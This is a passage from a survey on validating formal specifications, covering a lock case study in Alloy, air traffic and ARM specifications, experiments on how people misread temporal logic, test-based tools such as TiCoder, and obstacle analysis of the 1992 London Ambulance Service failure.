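The second version records which program made the latest request and makes that program wait until the other one makes a request. Its model satisfied all the requirements and passed all the earlier checks. Zave and Nelson still found it strange, so they thought of two more scenarios. In one, a program stops requesting the lock for good, perhaps because it has crashed, while the other continues to use the resource. The tool could not find a trace of this scenario, and this time the flaw was in the lock. A program can get the resource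 repeatedly only if the other one keeps requesting it.

In the other scenario, neither program ever requests the lock. The tool found no trace of this either, but here the fault was in the model. It allowed a run to idle only when no other action was possible, and an uninterested program can always make a request, so the programs were forced to use the lock. Zave and Nelson changed the model so that a run can also idle when the only possible actions are requests. They could not allow idling at all times, because a run could then idle forever while a program waited, and no lock would pass the check for starvation.

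They also noticed that the deadlock requirement depended on the internal workings of the lock. They rewrote it in terms of what the user programs can observe, so that it applied to any lock. Neither of the first two versions satisfied it.

The third version, the Peterson lock, was published in 1981 and combines the other two, granting a request if either of them would. It passes every check and satisfies every requirement. Zave and Nelson used it to test whether the specification S and the domain knowledge D imply the requirements R. The full model could not show this, because it satisfied R whether or not the implication held. They removed the locking mechanism, kept the domain and the interface, and used the tool to confirm that any trace satisfying S also satisfies R. S refers to the lock's record of what each program is doing, while R refers to what the programs are actually doing. The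 check succeeded because the domain model keeps the two equal. The false premise at Warsaw was a similar assumption, that what the sensors registered matched where the aircraft was.

Finally, Zave and Nelson made two checks of the model's simplifications by hand. In the model, a request changed two parts of the lock's memory in a single instant, which multiprocessors do not guarantee, so they split the action in two. The lock still passed. The split lengthened each program's cycle, so both programs needed eight steps to complete one. Alloy checks traces of up to ten steps by default, which seemed too close to eight, so they raised the limit to 16.

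In all, they list 12 checks, of which seven were automated and seven found a problem. Four of the seven problems came from automated checks. "Automated" means only that the tool computed the answer, since Zave and Nelson had to think of every question. The four scenarios about the domain did especially well:

| Scenario | What it exposed | What the specifier had to know |
|---|---|---|
| Both programs request the lock at some point | Nothing | Both programs want the resource |
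| Both programs are waiting at once | A model that hid deadlock, and a lock that could deadlock | The programs run independently, so their requests can coincide |
| One program stops for good and the other carries on | A lock that works only if both programs keep using it | Programs can crash or finish, and users want the other one to be unaffected |
| Neither program ever requests the lock | A model that forced programs to use the lock | Using the lock is optional |

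Each of these facts fits in a sentence, and none depends on what the two programs compute. Any experienced programmer would know them all, and someone could have listed them in advance, but nobody did. Zave and Nelson thought of the last two scenarios only after the second lock struck them as odd, and they had no procedure for deciding when to stop looking. Crash tolerance is also more something people want than a fact about the domain, and it is not mentioned in any of the three original requirements.

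The case study shows that a successful proof can be worthless and that a one-line scenario can expose this. It can't show how often this happens, because Zave and Nelson chose a textbook algorithm with two versions they knew were flawed.

### Larger specifications

McCluskey and colleagues developed and validated a specification with more than 1,000 axioms for Britain's National Air Traffic Services. It predicts conflicts between planned flights over the eastern half of the North Atlantic. One axiom sets the minimum vertical separation between certain aircraft at 4,000 feet if and only if at least one of them is supersonic and both are above flight level 430 (about 43,000 feet).

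They used five methods:

- a program checked the grammar of every axiom;
- an automatic translation turned the specification into an executable program, which they ran on test cases from experts;
- air traffic experts read the axioms in structured English;
- the researchers proved that the axioms were consistent and that certain properties followed from them;
- controllers entered flight paths into a simulator and asked it to explain its decisions.

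Each method uncovered errors. The tests were easy to rerun after every change, but a wrong prediction did not show which of the many axioms involved was at fault. Experts who read the axioms could locate a fault directly, but having them read the whole specification proved impractical. The project also had advantages that others lack. Its main question has a yes-or-no answer, its model has no changing state, and experts could say what the answer should be for a given pair of flights.

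Some of the benefit of these methods comes from writing the specification, before any tool runs it. Easterbrook and Callahan (1997), in *Formal Methods for V&V of partial specifications*, studied requirements for handling faults on the International Space Station. One long English sentence stated when all the devices on a data bus should switch to their backups. Easterbrook and Callahan asked four people, two of them domain experts, to rewrite it as a table of conditions, and received four different tables. One reason was that the sentence mixed "and" with "or", and English has no fixed rule for which to apply first. When they later built a formal model, an automated check found conditions that overlapped when they should not have. The overlaps came from the same unclear wording, so the check added little to what they had learned from the tables.

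In the flight guidance project, engineers also found many ambiguities while building and simulating their executable model. Heimdahl nevertheless thinks significant flaws would probably have remained if they had only tested the model without also checking it against separately written properties. The flight guidance requirements were already mature, whereas the space station's were still drafts, so the two projects' results are consistent if checking adds most once requirements are clear enough for people to agree on what they mean.

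### Validation obligations

A large specification changes many times, and any change may invalidate an earlier check. For verification, Event-B tools already handle this by generating a list of proof obligations, the statements that engineers must prove for the model to be consistent. Mashkoor and colleagues propose keeping a similar list for validation. A validation obligation links a requirement to a particular model and to a check that would give evidence that the model meets the requirement. The check might be a stored scenario, a test or a formula for a model checker. Some checks need a person, who might, for example, watch the display of a model of a car's exterior lights and judge whether the indicators blink as expected.

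Stock and colleagues build a five-step process around the idea. The specifier selects a requirement, writes an obligation for it, changes the model to satisfy the obligation, verifies that the model is consistent, and runs the check. If an older obligation then fails, two requirements may be in conflict.

Their own illustration shows how an obligation can be wrong. The requirement, for a lift that serves floors 0 to 2, is "The floor level will eventually equal 2". The formula they give for it is FG(x = 1), which means that from some moment on, x is always 1. If x is the floor number, a lift that never leaves floor 1 would pass, while a lift that goes to floor 2 and stays there would fail. The slip is harmless in an illustration, but a model checker would accept the motionless lift. It compares the model only with the formula, not with the English requirement, so the obligation itself needs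 validation.

Obligations must also still hold after refinement, which develops a model by adding detail in steps. *Failure divergence refinement for Event-B* (2025) points out that Event-B's standard proofs are designed to preserve safety properties (roughly, that nothing bad happens), but do not guarantee that a scenario remains possible. A refined lock that never granted a request would still satisfy mutual exclusion, but no program could ever get the resource. The paper adds an automatic check to ProB for a stricter relation between the original and refined models. If the relation holds, specifiers can carry over validated traces without reviewing them again.

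The main evidence for validation obligations comes from a new European standard for train control. Mashkoor and colleagues report that a formal development inspired by the idea uncovered around 40 issues in the original requirements document and led to changes in it. They found animations of the model extremely useful for helping railway experts understand and correct the issues. But they also write that managing changes to the model without validation obligations was cumbersome, which suggests that the full method was not yet in use. The 40 issues are therefore better evidence for modelling and animation than for the bookkeeping of validation obligations. Mashkoor and colleagues left controlled experiments to future work.

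### Using an existing system as the oracle

When the flight guidance model disagreed with its requirements, the engineers could look at systems that already worked. Heimdahl says those systems handled the unrecorded cases correctly because the engineers who built them had noticed the problems during manual development. He calls this "collateral validation" and warns that it will disappear if tools generate code directly from specifications. An existing system can therefore contain knowledge that nobody wrote down, and specifiers can extract some of it by running the specification and the system on the same inputs.

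*Trustworthy Specifications of ARM v8-A and v8-M System Level Architecture* (Reid, 2016) describes a five-year project of this kind at the processor designer Arm. An architecture specification defines what every instruction does, so that programs run correctly on any processor that conforms to it. Arm's two specifications, one for application processors and one for microcontrollers, filled more than 6,000 pages and covered 1,570 instruction encodings. Arm had written most of the content in "pseudocode", a program-like notation for human readers. Reid's team worked out exact rules for the notation, filled the gaps and built an interpreter to run it.

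They then ran the specifications on the test suite that Arm uses to check its processors. The suite had more than 11,000 programs for the 64-bit application architecture and more than 3,500 for microcontrollers. The specifications passed all the tests of individual instructions. The microcontroller specification also passed all the tests of system features such as memory protection, while the application specification passed at least 98% in each category. These figures leave out tests of debugging and multiprocessor features, which were just under half of the total.

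The comparison found faults on both sides. One failed test led Reid's team to a mismatch between the specification's English text and its pseudocode. The test had originally followed the pseudocode, while Arm's reference simulator followed the English. Someone had noticed the conflict earlier and changed the test to match the simulator. The architects told the team that the pseudocode was right, so the English text, the simulator and the altered test were all wrong. Agreement between sources is weak evidence that they are correct when someone has edited one to match another.

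Many of the microcontroller tests relied on instructions whose effects the specification leaves unpredictable. This had gone unnoticed because the processors happened to behave as the tests required. *ISA Semantics for ARMv8-A, RISC-V, and CHERI-MIPS* (Armstrong, Bauereiss and colleagues, 2019) describes an architecture specification as an "envelope" of allowed behaviours. A tester who runs one processor sees only some of these behaviours and cannot tell from them what else the specification allows.

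How a specifier should treat a fault in an existing system depends on how the specification will be used. A slide presentation from Arm (2017) advises that, to be useful, a specification of real-world hardware or software must include all the quirks of recent versions of the major implementations. This is right for someone who wants to prove that a program works on today's processors. In the Jackson/Zave framework, the processor is then part of the domain, and leaving out a quirk would make the domain knowledge false. For someone designing the next processor, the same document is the specification S, and copying the quirk would preserve a mistake. Tests can show a mismatch, but a person has to know whether the document is being used as domain knowledge or as S.

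An existing system also cannot help validate features it lacks. Arm's new microcontroller architecture added security features, and the official suite had no tests for them until the specification was available. Reid's team instead traced how data flowed through the specification as it ran, looking for ways that secret data could leak to code without permission to see it. The team found some cases where the specification failed to express what the architects intended, and others where it expressed their intention correctly but allowed possible attacks they had not considered. Reid considers the second kind of fault more important.

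In a later project, Reid (2017, *Who guards the guards?*) wrote a second, higher-level specification of the security guarantees that the microcontroller architecture was meant to provide. Processor designers who were not experts in formal verification could review it, and a tool checked the two specifications against each other. This found twelve bugs, two of them security bugs, in a specification that Arm had already tested extensively. The result supports Rushby's view that general properties can reveal faults that test cases miss. However, it is not a fair comparison of the two methods, because testing had already removed the bugs it was good at finding.

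### What these methods miss

Most automatic searches have a size limit. Zave and Nelson's final check covered two programs and 16 steps, so it could have missed a fault that takes 17 steps to appear. When a search fails to find a scenario, the specifier needs an explanation like the one for the missing contention scenario.

No tool can check a scenario that nobody has thought of. A colleague of Zave and Nelson who teaches formal methods reports that many students write one or two simple properties and conclude that their model is correct. Zave and Nelson suspect the students could not think of any others, and recommend thinking about the domain to find more.

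Checklists can also help. Rushby describes one by Jaffe and Leveson for systems that control physical processes. It requires the specification to cover what happens when any input fails to arrive. For every command that should have a noticeable effect, the specification must cover both the expected response and its absence. The list also includes a check for whether losing one source of data could stop a device from ever switching on. Rushby's example, published three months after the Warsaw accident, is a plane that cannot use its brakes on landing because a failed load sensor suggests that it is still in the air. A specifier can apply the list without knowing much about aircraft, because it records what engineers learned from earlier systems. But the list is not exhaustive, and somebody who knows aircraft has to decide whether such a lockout is a fault or a sensible precaution.

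Specifiers may also think of a property that their language cannot express. *What TLA+ can and can't check* (Wayne, 2026) lists several such properties. The main restriction is that a TLA+ property has to be true of every behaviour taken individually. This excludes reachability, the property that something is possible. For example, a game is winnable if at least one behaviour ends in a win. A specifier can check this indirectly by stating that no behaviour ends in a win and looking for a counterexample. This method does not work for "the player can still win from every position", because one counterexample can only show a win from one starting point.

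The restriction also excludes hyperproperties, which compare several behaviours. Wayne's example is that a phone should never use more power in energy-saving mode than in normal mode for the same sequence of actions. Showing a violation requires two runs that differ only in the mode. Many security properties are hyperproperties, including the requirement that secret data must not affect what an outsider can see. Statistical requirements, such as a limit on the response time for 95% of requests, are also hyperproperties.

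TLA+ also has no direct way to state a property that spans more than one step, such as "delete followed by undo restores the original", or a property about real time. Specifiers can get around some of these limits by adding a variable that records the system's history, or by putting two copies of the system in one model and comparing them. But the model then no longer corresponds directly to the system they want to build, and they have to get the additions right too.

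A different language would remove some of these restrictions. Alloy, for example, can check directly whether a behaviour is possible by searching for a trace. But no formal language helps with a property that nobody can define. As Wayne puts it, someone who cannot formalise the human notion of a bird cannot prove that an app recognises birds.

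## Can people tell whether a specification says what they meant?

Whatever method specifiers use, someone eventually has to understand what a formal text means. Formal methods researchers have often assumed that people can. For *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) searched for papers from 2012 to 2022 that said humans can interpret temporal logic, and found 25 that made this claim about specifications. None of the 25 reported asking anyone other than its authors to interpret a specification.

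### How well people read specifications

Siu and colleagues ran such an experiment with 62 adults, some recruited from formal methods research groups and the rest from a pool of general-public volunteers. The specifications were in signal temporal logic, which combines words such as "always" and "eventually" with numerical comparisons and exact time intervals. For example, a formula can require that a quantity z stay below 1.69 from time 470 to time 491.

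Each specification restricted how a blue team could move in a game of capture the flag on a grid. Blue wins by bringing a flag back to its home region while avoiding the red players, who stand still. In each of 30 cases, participants saw a starting position and a specification and chose one of three answers: every plan that meets the specification wins, at least one plan that meets it loses, or no plan can meet it.

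On average they got 45% right, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Half of the specifications were valid, meaning every plan that met them would win. Someone who answered "valid" every time, without reading the specifications, could expect to score about 50%.

Participants leaned towards answering that a specification was valid. Their answers were mostly right for valid specifications but mostly wrong for those that allowed blue to lose. Siu and colleagues suggest that people may have looked for one winning plan and stopped when they found it. This is a serious bias in a reviewer, who needs to notice any losing plan the specification allows.

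Familiarity with formal methods correlated only modestly with the score (0.28). The 13 participants most familiar with the subject were very confident, and just as confident when they were wrong. Siu and colleagues also describe earlier research on the specification language Z, in which trained computer scientists often relied on the habits of everyday language instead of reasoning logically. Years of experience predicted their accuracy better than their type of training did.

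The experiment covers only part of validation. The goal, winning the game, was simple and the same for everyone, and a model checker could have checked each specification against it. Participants only had to work out what a formula allows. Reviewers of real systems have to do that too, usually with longer formulas (the longest here had 49 symbols) and a vaguer idea of what the system should do.

A follow-up tested whether people do better if they work through examples. Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024), in *STL*, gave 55 people a similar game with two possible answers, valid and invalid. One group just answered. The other two groups first had to draw paths that met the specification, either three winning paths before answering "valid" or one losing path before answering "invalid". In one of these two groups, software checked whether each path met the specification.

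Overall accuracy was 65%, and the three groups did not differ significantly. Accuracy was higher than in the first experiment, but participants now chose between two answers instead of three, which made it easier to guess correctly. The scoring may have hidden some benefit from the software's feedback, because participants who received it could give up after three failed paths and guess, and Hurley and colleagues counted those guesses as wrong. The exercise was also limited because three winning paths do not show that no losing path exists, and someone who already believes a specification is valid has little reason to look for one.

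### Where readers go wrong

Other studies have looked at which mistakes people make with linear temporal logic (LTL), whose operators include G ("always"), F ("eventually"), X ("in the next state") and U ("until"). *Little Tricky Logic* (Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues, 2022) surveyed students on a logic course and 29 researchers who had encountered LTL before. Most questions were about a panel with a red, a green and a blue light. A second study, *Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic* (Greenman, Prasad and colleagues), added five more groups, including researchers at a symposium on temporal logic.

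The table gives the share of wrong answers for six of the groups. The first two rows come from the earlier study, which did not report a comparable rate for matching.

| Group | Putting a formula into English | Writing a formula from English | Matching a formula to a trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 57 students on a logic course | 23% | 47% | – |
| 29 researchers | 15% | 28% | – |
| 24 researchers, mostly from the symposium | 20% | 34% | 8% |
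| 22 students on a course about self-programming agents | 16% | 21% | 2% |
| 31 students before any lecture on LTL | 48% | 66% | 27% |
| 24 students on the same course, after a lecture | 39% | 63% | 20% |

The groups answered different sets of questions, so comparisons within a row are safer than comparisons between rows. Every group made more mistakes writing formulas than reading them, and matching a formula to a concrete trace was the easiest task for every group that did it. Even researchers misdescribed between a seventh and a fifth of formulas that were only a few symbols long.

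One formula that people often misread is

Red → X(X(X(Red)))

The formula means that if the red light is on in the first state, it is also on three states later, in the fourth. It places no condition on any other state. Many readers take it to mean that whenever the red light is on, it will be on again three states later, but that would require a G in front of the formula. Four of the 11 students Greenman and colleagues interviewed made this mistake, as did four of the researchers, though only some of the researchers saw the question. In the later study, which used the same formula with a blue light, three novices thought that once the light was on, it would stay on for the next three states.

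A few traces are enough to tell the three readings apart:

| The red light is | Correct reading | "Whenever" reading | "Stays on" reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| off, then on once, then off forever | true | false | false |
| on, off, off, repeated forever | true | true | false |
| on forever | true | true | true |

In the first trace, the light is off in the first state, so the formula's condition is false and the formula holds. Someone who tried only the third trace would not discover either misreading.

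"Until" causes a different kind of trouble, because the English word and the LTL operator differ in meaning. *Eventually, Understanding* (Prasad, Greenman and colleagues, 2026), which presents an LTL tutor, uses the example "no cookie until the homework is done". The formula ¬cookie U homework-done also requires the homework to be done eventually, so a child who never does the homework and never takes a cookie obeys the parent but violates the formula. About half of the 57 students in Greenman and colleagues' survey and nine of the 11 they interviewed missed this requirement when translating formulas into English. Others wrongly thought that x U y requires x to stop being true once y is true.

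A common mistake in writing formulas is just as hard to see. For "the red light is on in exactly one state", 14 people in the later study wrote F(Red ∧ X(G(¬Red))). This requires the light to be on at some point and off from then on, but it also allows the light to be on in any number of earlier states. Several researchers at the symposium made this mistake, and Greenman and colleagues found the same assumption in a published robotics paper. Someone who writes a formula under a misconception will probably reread it under the same one, so rereading one's own specification is a weak check.

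### Aids for reviewers

NASA's Formal Requirements Elicitation Tool (FRET) lets engineers write requirements in restricted English instead of writing the formula themselves. Each requirement has a fixed place for the condition, the responsible component, the timing and the required response. For example, an engineer might write that when the pressure is too low, the controller shall start injecting coolant within two seconds. FRET translates the sentence into temporal logic and shows its exact meaning in words and in a timing diagram. The engineer can also change the signals step by step in a simulator and see whether the requirement holds.

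This spares engineers the task at which people did worst in the LTL surveys. They still have to notice when the tool's exact interpretation differs from what they meant. The experiments above did not include FRET, but they tested English explanations and judgments about single traces, which resemble two of its features.

Siu and colleagues showed participants some specifications as raw formulas, some as indented English text and some as decision trees. Participants preferred the English text, but the format made no significant difference to their accuracy. A literal paraphrase can keep the ambiguity that caused the problem. As Greenman and colleagues point out, someone can turn "Red U Green" into "Red is on until Green is on" without revealing whether they understand it. A more useful paraphrase would add the points readers miss, which are that the green light must come on eventually and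 that the red one may stay on afterwards.

Paraphrase worked better in McCluskey and colleagues' air traffic project, where experts found errors by reading axioms in structured English. They could compare each axiom with rules they already knew. Participants in the capture-the-flag experiment had to work out the consequences of nested timing conditions, which translating the symbols into words did not spell out.

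Other tools show what a formula means through examples. *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (2024) describes STL Debugger, in which a user writes a formula in signal temporal logic, inspects plots of examples, and revises the formula if the examples look wrong. The researchers used it while formalising dangerous driving scenarios from an international standard, and they found it useful even though they already knew logic. They were reporting their own experience, which is weaker evidence than an experiment with other users.

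People who review a specification together in a meeting may notice different faults, but they may also share a misconception. Greenman and colleagues began their research after a colloquium where a roboticist's short introduction to LTL contained a mistake. Nobody pointed it out, though some of the audience knew the logic. The A-7 requirements had also passed two careful reviews before a tool found gaps in their tables. Neither example shows how many faults reviews usually catch.

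People may find more ambiguity when they read a sentence separately than when they read it together. When four people each turned Easterbrook and Callahan's space station sentence into a table, their disagreement showed that it was ambiguous. If they had discussed it together instead, they might have accepted the first interpretation someone offered confidently.

### Testing a specification on examples

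People can also judge concrete cases and let a tool compare their judgements with the formula. A sound specification rejects no acceptable behaviour, and a complete one rejects every unacceptable behaviour. (Logicians use both words differently.) Nobody can check either property directly, because that would require a list of everything the user would accept. *Evaluating LLM-driven User-Intent Formalization for Verification-Aware Languages* (Lahiri, 2024) defines versions of both properties that a tool can measure on a finite set of tests.

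Each test is a pair (i, o) of an input and an output that is correct for it. Let φ be the postcondition.

- φ is sound on the tests if φ(i, o) is true for every pair.
- To measure completeness, the tool changes each correct output o into several different outputs o′, called mutants. The completeness score is the share of mutated pairs (i, o′) that φ rejects.

A postcondition that is always true is sound but scores 0 for completeness, while one that is always false rejects every mutant but is not sound.

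Lahiri applied these measures to specifications in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. Postconditions in Dafny can contain phrases such as "for all x", which a computer cannot always evaluate by running them, so the tool uses the verifier to try to prove φ for each pair. The specifications came from an existing collection, and language models had written most of them. The researchers who compiled the collection had labelled each specification as wrong, weak or strong.

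One task was to find the elements that two arrays have in common. GPT-4, a language model, wrote two postconditions:

- every element of the result is in both arrays;
- no element occurs twice in the result.

The researchers labelled this specification as strong. But the first postcondition only restricts what may be in the result, and neither one requires anything to be there. Suppose the arrays are [3,4,5,6] and [5,7,4,10], so that the common elements are 4 and 5. The first postcondition should have been "an element is in the result *if and only if* it is in both arrays". The table compares the two versions:

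| Result | Is it what the user wants? | GPT-4's specification | Corrected specification |
|---|---|---|---|
| [4,5] | yes | accepts | accepts |
| [4] | no | accepts | rejects |
| [5] | no | accepts | rejects |
| [] | no | accepts | rejects |
| [6] | no | rejects | rejects |

The tool makes up to five mutants per test, and for lists it either drops one element or inserts a random one. GPT-4's specification accepts the mutants [4] and [5]. Rejecting only three of five mutants gives a score of 0.6, the score Lahiri reports. The tool never tried the empty list because it is two deletions away from [4,5]. Lahiri notes in the later essay on intent formalisation that a program that always returns the empty list would satisfy this specification.

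The measure also exposed at least two other specifications that people had wrongly labelled as strong. One was for the largest difference between any two numbers in a list, but it only required the result to be at least as large as every difference, so it rejects results that are too small but accepts ones that are too large. The tool mutates a number by randomly adding to it or subtracting from it, so this specification's score depends partly on luck.

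With few exceptions, specifications that people had labelled strong scored above 0.66 and those labelled weak scored below it. But Lahiri's tool could process only 64 of the 153 specifications. The method also relies on the tests being right. A few good specifications failed the soundness check because their tests contained copying errors, one of which gave the cube of 5 as 25.

### Choosing examples that candidates disagree on

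A user will answer only a few questions, so a tool should choose them carefully. TiCoder, a system for programming with language models, asks about cases where candidate programs behave differently. Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation*, describe how it works:

1. The user asks for a function in plain English.
2. A language model writes a set of candidate programs and a set of tests, some of which may be wrong.
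3. The tool runs every test on every candidate and counts how many candidates pass and how many fail. The test's score is the smaller count divided by the larger.
4. The tool shows the user the test with the highest score and asks whether it is correct.
5. If the user approves the test, the tool discards the candidates that fail it. If the user rejects the test, the tool discards the candidates that pass it. It can then ask another question.

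If five of ten candidates pass a test, the score is 1, and either answer removes half of them. If all ten pass, the score is 0, because the test cannot separate them.

In Fakhoury and colleagues' example, a user wants a function that recognises two groups of lowercase letters joined by one underscore, such as "aa_bb". One candidate program wrongly allows a capital letter at the start, another wrongly allows more than two groups, and a third is correct. The first two pass an incorrect test and the third fails it, so the test's score is 1/2. When the user rejects the test, only the correct program remains. The user has clarified what they meant without reading code or writing a formula. The tests they approve also form a small specification for checking later versions of the program.

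Fakhoury and colleagues tested the method on 15 people. Lahiri's essay calls them professional developers, but the study's table lists six from industry and nine from academia. Each participant did three short tasks, using a different version of the assistant for each. In every task, they had to identify the one correct program among five candidates.

| What participants did first | Correct answers | Average time |
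|---|---|---|
| Nothing; they saw all five programs | 40% | 328 seconds |
| Judged two tests as right or wrong | 84% | 284 seconds |
| Supplied the expected output for two tests | 64% | 254 seconds |

The improvement from 40% to 84% was statistically significant, but the improvement to 64% was not, and neither were the differences in time. Participants also reported less mental effort with either kind of test. Part of the gain came from the smaller choice left to participants who judged the tests correctly, since they had only three or four programs to choose from instead of five. Participants were judging programs against a description that the researchers had written and explained, rather than against their own intentions.

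One task shows why supplying outputs was harder. The function had to find the smallest number missing from a sorted list, counting from 0. For [1,2,4,6] the answer is 0. Everyone who saw a test with that answer approved it, but half of those who had to supply the answer wrote 3. Fakhoury and colleagues warn that people might not have noticed the error if the tool had proposed 3. That would fit the tendency to agree seen in the capture-the-flag experiment, although participants in another task rejected every false test they saw. Even one wrong answer makes the tool discard all the correct programs.

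The same idea works for temporal formulas. Roy and Huang (2026), in *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries*, built a tool that lists every formula up to a certain size that fits the user's answers so far. It picks two of them, finds a trace that satisfies only one, and asks the user whether that trace is acceptable. Their example is a robot that must deliver each object before it picks up another. To distinguish this rule from a weaker one that only requires a delivery some time after each pickup, the tool shows the trace "pickup, pickup, deliver". The user rejects it, which eliminates the weaker rule.

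In tests on 36 target formulas, with a program playing the user and labelling every trace correctly, the tool found every formula when it compared all the remaining candidates. After ten initial traces, it needed only 6.2 more questions on average, even with up to 5.1 million candidates. This is promising, because matching traces was also the easiest task in the LTL surveys. But a single wrong label would eliminate the intended formula. The robot example took 16 labels, and a person who got each one right 95% of the time, independently of the others, would get all 16 right only 44% of the time.

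### What examples cannot settle

Answers to questions about examples can only help a tool choose among the candidates it has produced. Fakhoury and colleagues ran TiCoder on 427 short programming problems, using a correct reference program instead of a user to answer the questions. A program picked at random from those GPT-4 wrote was correct 67% of the time. The top-ranked program was correct for 82% of the problems after one answer and 84% after five. For about 13% of the problems, none of GPT-4's 100 candidates was correct, so no answer could have led the tool to a correct one.

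The user may also be unable to judge an example. Few people know offhand whether 541 is the 100th prime number. In other cases, the user may have no intended answer for the example. For a function that divides by the length of a list, TiCoder selected the empty list as the example to ask about, and most of the candidates crashed on it. The right reply was "undefined", which the tool could not use to discard any candidates. The example revealed a missing precondition, but someone still had to decide whether the function should return an error, return 0 or never receive an empty list.

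A single correct output does not show which other outputs would be acceptable. If [4,5] is a correct list of the common elements, [5,4] may be correct too, and a tool that counts [5,4] as a mutant will penalise a good specification for accepting it. Some requirements, such as Wayne's about a phone's energy-saving mode, compare two runs, so nobody can judge them from a single example.

The examples users see also depend on the tool's model of the environment. Roy and Huang's tool can restrict its questions to traces that are possible in such a model, so that users do not waste time on impossible cases. If the model is wrong, however, the restriction can hide the cases that matter most. With a model built on the false assumption about wheels in Easterbrook's landing example, the tool would never show a trace in which the aircraft slides along a wet runway with its wheels still. A pilot who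 was asked about that trace would immediately recognise that withholding reverse thrust was wrong.

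## How do specifiers find out what is wanted and how the world behaves?

Requirements engineering is the work of finding out what people want a system to achieve (the requirements R, in the Jackson/Zave framework) and how the world around it behaves (the domain knowledge D). Formal methods can show that R and D conflict or have surprising consequences, but only after someone has gathered both.

### A dispatch system that worked as designed

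On 26 October 1992, the London Ambulance Service began to rely entirely on a new computer system to choose which ambulance to send to each emergency. According to The Independent's *Report prompts resignation of ambulance boss*, the service lost track of some emergency calls over the next 48 hours, sent several ambulances to a single incident, and left other callers waiting for hours. South West Thames Regional Health Authority's official *Report of the Inquiry Into The London Ambulance Service* (1993) concluded that the computers had not failed technically on those two days and that "overall the system did what it had been designed to do".

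The design depended on near-perfect information about where every ambulance was and what it was doing. Van Lamsweerde and Letier draw on the inquiry in *Handling Obstacles in Goal-Oriented Requirements Engineering* to list several reasons why the information was wrong. Some crews took a different vehicle from the one the system had allocated. Some did not press the buttons that reported their status, or pressed them in the wrong order. Radio blackspots blocked messages. The inaccurate data caused delays and more exception messages for staff to deal with. Callers then rang again to ask where their ambulance was, which the inquiry considered a main cause of the rise in calls on those days.

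In the framework's terms, D contained a false statement, as it did at Warsaw. Senior managers also treated something they wanted as a fact about the domain when they believed that introducing the system would by itself change how crews worked.

The failure on 4 November was technical. A minor programming error crashed the system, and the backup, which nobody had tested adequately, did not take over. Verification might have caught that error, but it could not have made the October assumption true. The October failure also had causes that better domain knowledge would not have removed, including incomplete software, patchy training and an impossible timetable. Newspapers reported that patients had died as a result, but the inquiry noted that no coroner's court had blamed a death on a late ambulance.

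### Asking, watching and showing

The most obvious way to learn what people want is to interview them. But people leave out what they take for granted, and managers may describe the official procedure when staff do something else. Watching people work can fill some of these gaps. Van Lamsweerde and Letier give "established work practice" as one reason ambulance crews took other vehicles. Someone who spent a few shifts at an ambulance station would probably have noticed this, even if no manager mentioned it.

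Specifiers also use scenarios, which are step-by-step stories about how people will use the system. A scenario gives users something definite to correct. At each step, specifiers can also ask what happens if a message arrives late or a person does something unexpected.

A prototype is a partial version of the system that people can try. It helps them judge screens and procedures that they would struggle to imagine from a document. But a prototype shows how the system behaves, and the world around it may behave differently in real use than in the demonstration. The London ambulance system, for example, could have looked excellent in a demonstration that used accurate positions for every ambulance.

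Jackson's problem frames help specifiers decide what to ask. A frame describes a common kind of problem, the parts of the world it involves, and what the specifier must show to solve it. In an information display problem, for example, the software has to report the state of something in the world, so the specifier must show that the report will match that state. The valve indicator at Three Mile Island posed this problem. In a required behaviour problem, the software has to make part of the world behave in a certain way.

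The London system combined the two, because it recorded where the ambulances were and used that record to direct them. A specifier who treated the record as a separate problem would have had to ask how it would be corrected when crews reported late or not at all. A specifier can get this question from the frame without knowing anything about ambulances, but only someone who knows the crews can answer it.

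### Goals and obstacles

To build a goal model, the specifier starts from what people want to achieve and works towards what each person or component must do. Asking "how?" divides a goal into subgoals, and asking "why?" finds the larger goal behind it. The specifier stops dividing when each subgoal can be assigned to a single agent, such as a program, a device or an ambulance crew. A subgoal for the software becomes part of the specification S. A subgoal for any other agent is an assumption, because the software cannot enforce it. As with R in the Jackson/Zave framework, each goal must follow from its subgoals and the domain knowledge.

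First drafts of goals tend to be too optimistic. Alrajeh, Kramer and colleagues, in *Generating Obstacle Conditions for Requirements Completeness*, blame a natural inclination to imagine systems in which the software and its environment always behave as expected. Obstacle analysis is a way of correcting this. An obstacle to a goal is a condition that meets two tests:

- together with the domain knowledge, it implies that the goal fails;
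- it is consistent with the domain knowledge, so it could actually happen.

Van Lamsweerde and Letier applied the method to the London system. The service had to send an ambulance within three minutes, and the ambulance had to be close enough to arrive within another 11. One subgoal was that it would then arrive on time. The analysis of that subgoal goes as follows:

1. **State the goal.** Whenever an ambulance has been sent to an incident within 11 minutes' drive, it arrives within 11 minutes: G(sent ∧ near → F≤11 arrived).
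2. **Negate it.** At some point an ambulance has been sent to an incident within 11 minutes' drive, and for the next 11 minutes it has not arrived: F(sent ∧ near ∧ G≤11 ¬arrived).
3. **Ask what success requires.** The incident must remain the ambulance's destination until it arrives, and the ambulance must keep getting closer.
4. **Negate each condition.** This gives two obstacles: the destination changes or somebody cancels the journey, or the ambulance stops or goes the wrong way.
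5. **Look for causes.** The crew might confuse two locations or forget the destination. The ambulance might break down, get stuck in traffic, or get lost because the crew does not know the area.
6. **Change something.** The specifier can revise the goal, the domain or the specification so that the obstacle no longer occurs or does less harm.

The domain knowledge in step 3 is slightly too strict. An ambulance four minutes away could wait at a junction for a minute and still arrive on time, so it does not have to get closer at every moment. This mistake is fairly harmless because it produces a false alarm, which someone who knows ambulances can dismiss. If the specifier had left out a condition for success, there would have been no alarm.

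Changing one goal usually affects other goals. To allow for breakdowns, van Lamsweerde and Letier weaken the goal so that an ambulance has to arrive only if it does not break down on the way. The weaker goal is realistic, but it can be met even when a breakdown leaves a patient without an ambulance. They therefore strengthen a related goal, so that every reported incident must eventually get an ambulance that does not break down before it arrives.

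The table shows what a specifier would need to know to find some of the obstacles, with changes that van Lamsweerde and Letier propose.

| Obstacle | What the specifier has to know | Possible change |
|---|---|---|
| The crew gets lost | Crews do not know every part of London | Divide the city into areas and allocate ambulances within them |
| The crew misses an order on the ambulance's terminal | Crews are not always looking at the terminal | Add an audible signal |
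| The crew presses the wrong status button | People make mistakes with buttons | Have the terminal signal an error when it expects a different button |
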